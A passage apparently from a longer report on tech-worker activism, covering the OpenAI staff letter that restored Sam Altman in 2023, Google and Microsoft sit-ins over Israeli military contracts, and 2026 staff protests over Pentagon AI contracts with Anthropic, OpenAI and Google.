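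The company's leaders were also campaigning. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified in 2026 that directors had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and saying, "There's been an evil coup". Accounts differ on who wrote the letter. According to Fortune's (2023) article on the share sale, a venture capital firm was understood to have helped draft it, while another account says longtime employees with the most equity wrote it. If the firm did take part, outsiders who stood to lose a great deal of money helped word the staff's demand.

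The letter also combined several questions that a ballot could have separated: whether the board was competent, whether its members should go, whether Altman should return, and whether the signatory would leave if he didn't. Someone who wanted the board members to go and Altman to return, but didn't plan to leave, might still have signed. The text left some room for this, since the signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" before promising to do so imminently.

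Signing the letter did not necessarily mean trusting Altman, as the cases of Murati and Sutskever show. Murati later testified that Altman had "undermined" her and had not always told the truth (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. Both still asked for him back. Sutskever explained why at the trial: "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi (2026), *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). That reason left open whether Altman had deserved to be dismissed.

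Other employees had mixed motives. In *Artificial* (2024), a Wall Street Journal podcast, the reporter Keach Hagey said that Altman was an inspiring leader and that staff believed they were building one of the most important products in the history of technology. Hagey said they were also enjoying it and would soon be able to sell their shares. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars were at stake. Nobody has measured how much each motive mattered. Sutskever, whose stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, said under oath that he had not been worried about losing his equity that weekend.

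Finally, because the threat worked, the 747 signatories kept their jobs, salaries and shares, whereas strikers lose wages even when they win. Only Brockman and the few researchers who had resigned on Friday had risked leaving without an assured job. The signatories also had little need for the legal protections that matter to a small group of protesters, because no employer can fire nearly everyone.

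### What later testimony added about the board's case

The directors were slow to explain themselves. In May 2024 Toner said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. Her best-known example, reported by Fortune (2024), was that the board learned about the November 2022 launch of ChatGPT on Twitter.

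Much more came out through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another co-founder, who accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich themselves. The case went to trial in spring 2026. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, which he put into a 52-page document at the request of directors. He confirmed that he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. McCauley described "repeated crisis events" stemming from Altman's behaviour. Toner testified that the cause was "a pattern of behavior" rather than any one thing, and said the pattern concerned his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune (2026)).

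Two of the episodes concern deployment decisions, the first of which is the launch of ChatGPT. Altman described it as a "research preview" of existing technology and said that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, though he acknowledged that he had probably not emailed directors about this release. The omission may have been innocent, since few people expected much of ChatGPT at the time. But a board that learns of a release from social media has no chance to delay, change or stop it. McCauley called this "extremely concerning".

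The other episode concerns the model GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits, testified that no board should accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that the lawyer's account was accurate. Sutskever's document covered the same episode, but in an October 2025 deposition he conceded that he had heard about it from Murati and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

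Sutskever also said in the deposition that most of his screenshots had come from Murati and that it had not occurred to him to speak to several of the people he named. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. This was a serious misjudgement, because the board's plan depended on them coming to work on Monday.

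The jury found for OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict concerned Musk's claims about the charity, so it doesn't settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

### Did the staff correct a mistake or disable a safeguard?

The case for the staff starts with how little the board told them. The directors gave a single sentence about candour and, the staff wrote in their letter, never provided evidence for it. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told colleagues that the dismissal followed "a breakdown in communication" and had nothing to do with safety. Even Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, promised to investigate how they had handled the dismissal, because the process had "seriously damaged our trust" (PYMNTS). Taylor, who became the board's chairman, said in 2024 that an outside review had found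 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not prompt the decision. Madry's resignation also fits this view, since his job was to evaluate AI risks and he might have been expected to side with a board that was acting on them.

On this reading, four people made a grave decision badly, and the employees who knew the company best reversed it before it wrecked the organisation and left the board with nothing to govern. Sutskever made a related point at the trial when he said, "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

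Critics of the letter point out that OpenAI had given control to directors without shares so that they could act against the company's financial interests when the mission required it. The staff did have shares, and a sale of them was pending. In the interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui, a nonprofit-law scholar, said that employees wanted Altman back because "they all have an interest in the for-profit", and that few people were left to stand up for the nonprofit. On this view, the letter removed three of the four directors who had tried to hold a chief executive to account, and showed their successors that they could be removed for doing the same.

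This reading could be right even if the directors hadn't found a dangerous model. A board that meets a few times a year depends on the chief executive for most of what it knows. If he misleads the board, it can't judge whether any release is safe, so his candour is a safety matter. Lightcap's and Taylor's statements are therefore compatible with the directors' complaint, which was about candour from the beginning.

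Toner said the directors had kept their plans secret, which angered staff, because they expected Altman to undermine them if he got any hint of what they were planning. Sutskever said he had kept his document from Altman because Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear. Secrecy let the board act, but it also meant the directors had not won anyone's support beforehand. When their opponents pushed back, they could not show that anyone supported them, which is also a problem for workers who stop work without a vote.

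The letter also exposed a general weakness in this kind of oversight. The board had authority over OpenAI, but the people who built the models could leave. Microsoft already had a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power, so staff who moved there could have carried on with similar work under a company that answers to shareholders, with no nonprofit board above it. The directors could dismiss Altman, but they could keep supervising the research only if the researchers stayed. Google's engineers had withheld labour from a project they opposed when they refused to build the air gap, whereas OpenAI's staff threatened to continue their work at another company.

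A threat of mass resignation therefore strengthens whatever most of the staff want, whether or not that is caution. In November 2023, they wanted a particular chief executive, a promising company and, in many cases, a share sale. If staff had backed the board, the same threat could have protected it. A safety board that most employees distrust or hardly know is in a weak position against an executive they like.

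Later events give the critics some support. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that she had worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who left. During 2024 OpenAI disbanded her team and the Superalignment team, which was responsible for keeping advanced AI under human control, and several safety researchers resigned. But Campbell also said that the company had been shifting from research to products during her years there. The old board might not have stopped that shift, and it had considered handing OpenAI to Anthropic.

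Both readings may be partly right, since the directors could have had good grounds for dismissing Altman and still have done it so badly that no workforce would have accepted it. Testimony since 2024 has made the complaint about candour considerably more believable than it looked that weekend, because Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley all gave broadly similar accounts under oath. But several of these accounts draw on some of the same sources, and the specific claims about safety reviews remain much less certain.

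More evidence would help to decide between these readings. Records of the GPT-4 Turbo review could show whether Altman misled colleagues about it, and the full findings of the outside investigation could show how the investigators assessed Sutskever's document. Data on how signing varied with equity would also help. If recent hires with little equity signed as early and as readily as people with millions at stake, the share sale probably mattered less than critics think. Researchers could still run an anonymous survey of employees from that time, asking whether they would have signed if signatures had been secret, and whether they would have signed after reading the 52 pages. People's memories will have shifted since, particularly as their shares have become more valuable.

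The new board's conduct is perhaps the best test of whether the staff's threat led to better oversight. If the board has delayed or stopped a release that Altman wanted, the staff replaced a clumsy safeguard with one that works. A record without such a case would be harder to interpret, since nothing may have needed stopping, or directors may have held back because of what happened to the last board.

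## Sit-ins over Israeli military contracts at Google and Microsoft

Between 2024 and 2025, small groups of employees at Google and Microsoft occupied offices and interrupted events to try to end their employers' work for the Israeli government. The groups were much smaller than the one at OpenAI, where nearly everyone signed the letter that brought Sam Altman back. Both companies fired the participants. Google kept its contract. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit, though probably more because of a newspaper investigation than because of the protests.

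### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI services. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), the companies agreed not to shut down their services in Israel or deny them to particular government bodies. On its face, this bars Google from refusing to serve the army while it serves the health ministry.

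Google has said the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. The objectors pointed to documents published by The Intercept, which Courthouse News noted suggested that Israel could use the technology for surveillance. Both statements could be true, since a general-purpose cloud service can be used for surveillance even if it wasn't designed for it.

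The campaign against the contract, No Tech for Apartheid, included Google and Amazon workers as well as outside supporters. Its members at Google first tried to raise their objections within the company. One of them, who gave her name as Montes, said they had taken the issue to executives, spoken at company meetings and handed out fliers at tables in the offices (OPB's *Google worker says the company is ‘silencing our voices’* (2024)). Staff at Google DeepMind also objected to Nimbus, and it later became an issue in their union campaign.

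Another participant, Skaf, who had worked at Google for fifteen years, alleges in a lawsuit that those channels became more restricted. The judge's summary of her allegations appears in Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026). In 2021 Skaf asked whether Nimbus complied with the AI principles that Google had adopted after the Maven protest, and signed a petition against the contract. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Google's moderators told staff to avoid discussing events in Israel and Palestine. They left up a colleague's message that "Israel will prevail", apparently because it predated the guidance, but removed Skaf's post saying the same of Palestine and temporarily banned her from the platform. In March 2024 a news site published her name, workplace and internal posts.

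### The sit-ins of April 2024

On 16 April 2024, employees occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, for nearly ten hours (Alba and Love, 2024, *Sundar Pichai fires 28 Google workers protest over Israeli contract*). Others protested in Seattle. OPB put the total at more than 100 people, fewer than one in a thousand of the roughly 180,000 employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at the time.

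In New York the protesters sat on the tenth floor, handed out leaflets and gave speeches. In Sunnyvale they went to the office of Thomas Kurian, who ran Google Cloud. Kurian was away and the office was open. A small group taped a banner inside the window to demand that he drop Project Nimbus, according to the judge's account in Legal Newsline. Employees who weren't sitting in acted as go-betweens for the protesters and company security, Courthouse News reported. Google called the police, who arrested nine people for trespassing.

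Google dismissed 28 employees the next day. Its head of security, Chris Rackow, wrote to staff that protesters "took over office spaces, defaced our property, and physically impeded the work" of colleagues, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google fires 28 workers over sit-in protesting its business ties with Israel* (2024). Sundar Pichai then wrote that Google was a business and not a place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics. He had supported the 2018 walkout, but those protesters left the building and were not objecting to a Google customer.

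A second round of firings came about a week later. The campaign said that Google had actually dismissed 30 people in the first round and had now dismissed "over 20" more, for a total above 50 (Newsday). It accused the company of punishing anyone who had been near the protest, including people with no part in the campaign (Los Angeles Times, *Google fired at least 20 additional workers after last week's Gaza protest*, 2024). Google maintained it had confirmed that everyone it dismissed was personally involved in disruptive activity inside its buildings. The two sides may partly have disagreed about what counts as involvement, for example whether a go-between who talks to security is a participant or a bystander.

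Neither the sit-ins nor the publicity about the firings led to any known change in the contract.

### The fired workers' legal claims

On 29 April 2024, the dismissed workers filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board. They said Google had fired about 50 people or put them on leave for real or "perceived" participation in a peaceful protest that was "directly and explicitly connected to their terms and conditions of work" (Claims Journal). The docket, NLRB's *Google, LLC* (2024), lists the alleged violation as retaliation for concerted activities. The charge was still open in September 2025, according to HR Dive.

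The wording of the charge addresses the problem that later defeated the Microsoft organisers, whose invitation was only indirectly linked to a demand about working conditions. According to Skaf, the Google protesters demanded an end to the harassment and censorship of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim employees, as well as the cancellation of Nimbus. This gives them a better argument about the purpose of their protest, but their method is a bigger difficulty because US law gives little protection to people who occupy their employer's premises.

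Some of the workers have also sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employers from punishing people for opposing discrimination. In *Anderson v. Google*, the company argued that the protest was unreasonable given its interest in "a harmonious and efficient operation". HR Dive reported that Judge Beth Labson Freeman wanted more facts before deciding whether it was, and that in September 2025 she let the federal claims proceed but dismissed some state and local claims. In July 2026 a New York judge, Jesse Furman, also allowed part of Skaf's case to continue.

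In these early rulings, a judge decides whether the workers would have a case if their allegations were true. A win for the workers would not affect Nimbus, because the claims concern how Google treated its employees. But the lawsuits could force Google to hand over internal records about how it chose whom to fire, which would help settle whether it fired bystanders.

### From a petition to an occupied office at Microsoft

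The No Azure for Apartheid campaign began at Microsoft in May 2024, a month after the Google sit-ins, with support from No Tech for Apartheid. The campaign petitioned the company to end the Israeli government's contracts for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and to protect employees who spoke up for Palestinians.

At first Microsoft mostly tolerated the campaign. The labour board's lawyers found that one organiser had regularly emailed senior leaders about Gaza, and that the company took no action over the launch of the campaign or the petition (NLRB). That changed in October 2024, when organisers held a vigil on its campus near Seattle. Hossam Nasr, who helped start the campaign, said the vigil was "to honor the victims of the genocide", and that Microsoft dismissed him by phone the next day (In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*). Microsoft's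 security staff had objected that the event was unauthorised and had an outside sponsor, and that the organisers had advertised it to non-employees. Microsoft fired two organisers for breaking company policy and refusing to move the vigil.

The protests became more disruptive in 2025. In April two engineers interrupted Microsoft's fiftieth-anniversary celebrations, and in May another interrupted a keynote speech by its chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft fired two of the three and brought forward the departure of the third, who had already resigned. By August activists had set up an encampment at the company's headquarters.

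On 26 August protesters entered the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and livestreamed a sit-in. They renamed the building after Mai Ubeid, a Palestinian engineer killed in Gaza, LeadDev reported. Police arrested seven people and released them the same evening. Smith held a press conference in his office a few hours later and said only two of the seven were current Microsoft employees. He also said they had blocked people from entering, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft president Brad Smith reclaims his office*.

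Microsoft fired both employees, Anna Hattle and Riki Fameli, who learned of it by voicemail. It also fired Nisreen Jaradat and Julius Shan, who had taken part in the encampments. The company cited serious breaches of its policies and said that recent demonstrations had "created significant safety concerns" (Dawn). The protesters believed that their work was helping to kill civilians, and that a rule about who may enter an office mattered very little by comparison.

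### What Microsoft cut and what it kept

On 25 September 2025, less than a month after those firings, Smith told staff that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit within Israel's defence ministry. The unit was Unit 8200, the military's signals-intelligence branch. On 6 August the Guardian, working with the magazines +972 and Local Call, had reported that it was using Azure to store huge numbers of intercepted phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

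Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that reviewers checked this using Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, because the company promises not to read its customers' data. These records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI products.

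Microsoft kept the rest of its business with the Israeli government. Smith said the decision did not affect the company's cybersecurity work for Israel and other countries in the region. Two weeks later, human rights groups published a letter urging Microsoft to suspend any other business that was contributing to abuses by the Israeli military and other state bodies (Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025)). The staff campaigners had asked Microsoft to end all the contracts, so they got a small part of what they wanted.

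The cut ended one deployment of Microsoft's products but did much less to limit the surveillance itself. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the intercepted calls out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's report, weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*.

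In November 2026 the Guardian published documents showing that the Israeli military had put 3.5 million photographs on Amazon's cloud to track Palestinians by facial recognition, according to Perspektif's *İsrail’in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon’un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026). The documents show that the military had another large American supplier for surveillance work, much as the Pentagon had alternatives when Google left Maven. They don't confirm that the planned transfer of phone calls took place, because the photographs are a different kind of data.

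Microsoft's restrictions were reportedly complicating a US prosecution in October 2026. The defendant, accused of joining the 7 October attack, challenged the process for authenticating six recordings (The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*).

### Why Microsoft acted

The order of events in 2025 makes it unlikely that the occupation of Smith's office set off the review.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
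| 6 August | The Guardian reports on Unit 8200's use of Azure |
| 15 August | Microsoft announces a review of the allegations |
| 26 August | Protesters occupy Smith's office |
| By 28 August | Microsoft has fired four employees |
| 25 September | Microsoft announces that it has cut the services |

The press investigation is the most likely main cause. Microsoft opened the review nine days after the Guardian's article and focused it on the article's allegations. Smith thanked the newspaper, saying some of its sources were outside Microsoft and had information the company could not access without breaking its privacy commitments.

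Events earlier in the year support the same conclusion. The Associated Press had reported in February on the Israeli military's use of Azure, and staff had protested for a year. In May, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. AFSC's *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians* describes the September decision as a reversal of that stance. Between May and September, Microsoft had received an allegation about a named unit, a particular data centre and a use that its rules prohibited.

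Smith did not credit the protesters, but that is weak evidence that they had no influence, because a company that has just fired people for occupying an office has good reason not to say that the protest worked. He announced the decision to employees first, acknowledged that many of them cared about it, and had already discussed the subject at a staff meeting. The campaign had also spent more than a year making it awkward for Microsoft to ignore a new allegation. It may therefore have made the company quicker to investigate or more willing to announce the result.

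Staff may have mattered more as sources than as protesters. The Guardian drew on leaked Microsoft documents, people inside the company and Israeli intelligence sources. Nobody has shown that the campaign persuaded any of the Microsoft sources to come forward, though it could have done so by telling colleagues what Azure was being used for. Nasr said he had worked on the platform without knowing about its military role.

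Less evidence connects investors with the decision. Some shareholders had asked that summer for a report on how well Microsoft checks its customers' human rights conduct, but Smith did not mention them, and there is no sign that large investors threatened to sell. Microsoft may have been more concerned about where the data was stored, because European privacy law is strict and the company sells cloud storage to many European governments.

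### Why a broken rule counted for more than a moral objection

Microsoft's standard terms of service prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* reported the block as a response to a breach of those terms. Staff had objected to the same customer on moral grounds since 2024.

The first was a reason that did not require them to take a side in the war or invite demands to drop other customers, the difficulty Wayfair had faced in 2019. Smith could say that Microsoft had applied the same rule in every country for more than two decades. He also reminded staff that Microsoft "is not a government or a country".

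A breach also strengthens the company's legal position, because a supplier that suspends a service over broken terms is using a right it already has, while one that drops a contract because it disapproves of the customer may owe damages. Microsoft had a commercial reason to act as well. Smith told employees that protecting privacy has business value because customers need to trust Microsoft's services. A rule against mass surveillance gives them little reason for that trust if the company doesn't enforce it after a newspaper has described a violation in detail.

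The same reasoning limited Microsoft's response. One unit's breach was a reason to disable the subscriptions involved, but not to stop selling cybersecurity to the rest of the government. Employees who object to the whole relationship will always find such a remedy too small.

Google's objectors had no comparable rule to use. Skaf appealed to the AI principles, but Google could interpret and rewrite those as it liked. Google has said that the Israeli ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service, so a breach could in theory matter. But Google also promised not to deny service to particular government bodies, so if a ministry broke the terms, Google would face a legal argument against cutting it off that Microsoft apparently did not. It is unclear whether the terms or the promise would prevail.

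Money may explain some of the difference, but probably not much. If Google's share of Nimbus is half, it is worth about forty times the $15 million Google expected from Maven, but that is still small compared with Alphabet's 2023 revenue of about $307 billion. Microsoft did not publish the value of the subscriptions it disabled, but it gave up only part of one customer's business.

### What a few people can achieve

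Google and Microsoft lost little by firing the protesters. The 50 or so people Google dismissed were about one in 3,600 of Alphabet's employees, and the four Microsoft fired in August 2025 were about one in 57,000 of its employees. No reports suggest that any of them held jobs that would be hard to fill. The nine engineers who refused to build Google's air gap were also few, but they withheld work that the company wanted, whereas a sit-in in an executive's empty office delays hardly any work.

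The participants in a small protest are also easy to identify. Google could not have fired the 20,000 people who walked out in November 2018, but it could fire everyone it connected with the sit-ins and still operate normally the next morning. If the workers are right that some of those people were only watching, others will also have learned from the firings to stay away from the next protest. And when most people in the room are outsiders, as they were in Smith's office, management can say that the campaign doesn't represent its staff.

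Wider support might not have led Google to drop Nimbus, but it would have made it much harder for the company to fire the protesters. The campaigners could reasonably answer that they had already tried petitions and meetings for years, and that waiting for a majority meant accepting the contract in the meantime.

The protesters did get attention. Within hours of the occupation, Microsoft's president was answering questions about Israeli contracts on camera; the petition had never led to that. Attention helps most when there is something specific to find out. A cloud company that has promised not to look at its customers' data may not know that one of them is breaking its rules. An engineer who notices unusual storage use, or an intelligence officer who knows what is stored there, can reveal this.

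Microsoft seems to have accepted part of this argument. In June 2026, after completing its investigation, it announced stricter human rights checks on contracts with security agencies worldwide and new internal channels for employees to report concerns (אדלסון, 2026, *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200*). Employees can now report a suspected breach without staging a sit-in, but Microsoft still decides whether to act on the report.

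## Staff protests over the Pentagon's AI contracts in 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told its officials to add a new term to every AI contract allowing the military to use the product for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused the term, and the government tried to shut it out of federal work. OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and Google accepted it. Employees of OpenAI and Google protested. OpenAI renegotiated part of its contract within three days. Google signed its contract two months later and kept it.

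### The two restrictions Anthropic kept

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

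In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law predated what AI can do with data about Americans.

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats seem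 inconsistent, as the judge later pointed out, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic feared that these measures together would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone.

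### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company did not fit the older law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. The Pentagon could still buy AI from another company.

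The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the designation under the other law, passed in 2018. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

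The 2018 law is broader. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that it covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, and that the majority saw no need for a bad motive, writing that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot use old versions for ever. Judge Henderson dissented, warning that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same designation.

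On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so as of 20 November, according to *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026). Morse expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had overturned similar rulings before.

For staff at other developers, the most important part of the September ruling is the majority's holding that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI. If the ruling stands, a company that refuses the term because its employees persuaded it to also risks exclusion.

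### "We Will Not Be Divided"

While Anthropic was still negotiating, employees of Google and OpenAI began signing a joint letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". It asked the leaders of both companies to stand together and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Anthropic, a competitor of both companies, had set the same two restrictions.

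The number of signatures on the letter grew quickly. An early count, reposted by Lee (2026), had 176 names from Google and 47 from OpenAI. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) put the total at more than 200 on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported nearly a thousand.

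The letter's organisers checked that signatories worked for the companies but let them withhold their names from the public, and about half did. This made signing somewhat more like a secret ballot and avoided a weakness of the 2023 letter at OpenAI, where colleagues could see who had signed. But the signatories did not threaten to stop work or resign, so the two companies had very little to lose by ignoring them.

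In March, a group of employees from OpenAI and Google also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, acting in a personal capacity. In the California case, 38 people from the industry argued that the government's measures would discourage experts from openly debating the risks of AI. Judge Lin cited the brief in support of her finding that the measures would deter people from speaking. She had plenty of other evidence, and the government did not contest that finding, so the brief probably made little difference to the result. Still, it was unusual for employees to help a competitor resist a demand that OpenAI had already accepted and Google would accept in April.

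News coverage of these protests describes none at xAI.

### What OpenAI renegotiated

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on Friday 27 February, the same day the government acted against Anthropic. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two red lines and had a third, against automated high-stakes decisions such as social credit scores. It also said its contract protected its red lines better than Anthropic's contract had. The models would run only in the cloud, under safety filters that OpenAI controlled, with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved.

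The contract allowed the Pentagon to use the models "for all lawful purposes". It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing law, but critics quickly noticed a gap. American agencies can legally buy location records, browsing histories and financial details from data brokers. An AI system could combine these into a detailed picture of someone's life without using any data the contract clearly counted as private.

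OpenAI employees questioned the deal in public. Some customers cancelled their ChatGPT accounts and moved to Claude, which rose to first place in Apple's App Store, The Decoder reported. Sam Altman then asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, for changes to the contract. On Monday 2 March he wrote to staff that OpenAI should not have rushed to announce the deal the previous Friday. He said the company had been trying to calm the dispute, but added, "I think it just looked opportunistic and sloppy."

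Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published the new wording, which the two sides had agreed on but not yet signed. It prohibited intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract.

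The rest of the contract did not change, including the Pentagon's right to use the models for all lawful purposes and the clause on autonomous weapons. That clause stops the models from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to today's rules, so a later change in policy would not loosen it.

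The new surveillance clause is narrower than it first appears. It covers "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so the Pentagon could argue that information about Americans collected during some other task falls outside it. It also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which lawyers could read either as a reminder that the law applies or as a limit on the promise. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's muddled explanations had only raised more questions about how far the company would go along with the government. Still, the amendment names purchased data, the gap critics had identified, and on paper that is a real change to a deployment decision.

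It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to staff. Altman explained himself to employees before he posted the same message publicly, which suggests that he was worried about their reaction. But the customers left at the same time, which cost OpenAI money. The Pentagon also gave up little by agreeing, because it had always said that it did not intend to spy on Americans. One of its officials told Axios that the new language showed the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place."

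### Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation

Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's robotics and consumer hardware division since November 2024, resigned on 7 March. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026) called her the company's most senior hardware executive. She resigned five days after the amendment, so her resignation cannot have caused it.

The amendment had not addressed Caitlin Kalinowski's main complaint, which was about how OpenAI made the decision. According to Michigan Public (2026), she wrote that surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She accepted that AI has an important role in national security and expressed deep respect for Altman. The Nightly's *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski resigns over Pentagon AI deal*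 quotes her calling the problem "a governance concern", because OpenAI had announced the deal before defining its guardrails.

Altman had already conceded much of this when he said the company had rushed. OpenAI could improve the contract's wording afterwards, but that would not give employees the discussion Kalinowski thought they should have had first. As far as is known, no other executive resigned with her, and OpenAI made no further changes in response.

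### Google signs in April

Google was negotiating a similar contract that spring. On 27 April, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that hundreds of the company's AI researchers had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to keep Google's AI out of all classified military work. They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes".

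The journalist Beatrice Nolan reported that the April letter had close to 600 signatures when news of the likely deal leaked. By 4 May it had around a thousand, according to a Google DeepMind researcher who spoke to her anonymously. The joint letter with OpenAI employees had reached a similar total, but it opposed two uses of AI, whereas the April letter opposed a whole category of work.

Google signed the contract anyway. It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so. The DeepMind researcher said management's closest thing to a reply to the letter was a memo about responsible AI and military partnerships, which did not explicitly acknowledge the contract.

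Lawyers and academics who compared the agreements thought Google's was weaker than OpenAI's. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its models for certain kinds of mass surveillance, and that Google's did not. But only part of OpenAI's contract is public, and Bullock cautioned that other clauses might undercut the guarantee.

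| Subject | OpenAI, 27 February | OpenAI, after 2 March | Google, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes | No change | Any lawful purpose |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | "Not intended for" mass surveillance, with no enforceable duty |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction where law or policy requires human control | No change | "Not intended for" use without appropriate human oversight, with no enforceable duty |
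| Safety filters | OpenAI controls them | No change | Google must adjust them if the government asks |

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He called it "Shameful" and objected that Google could not veto any use and had agreed to change its safety filters on request.

### A sick-out by one engineer

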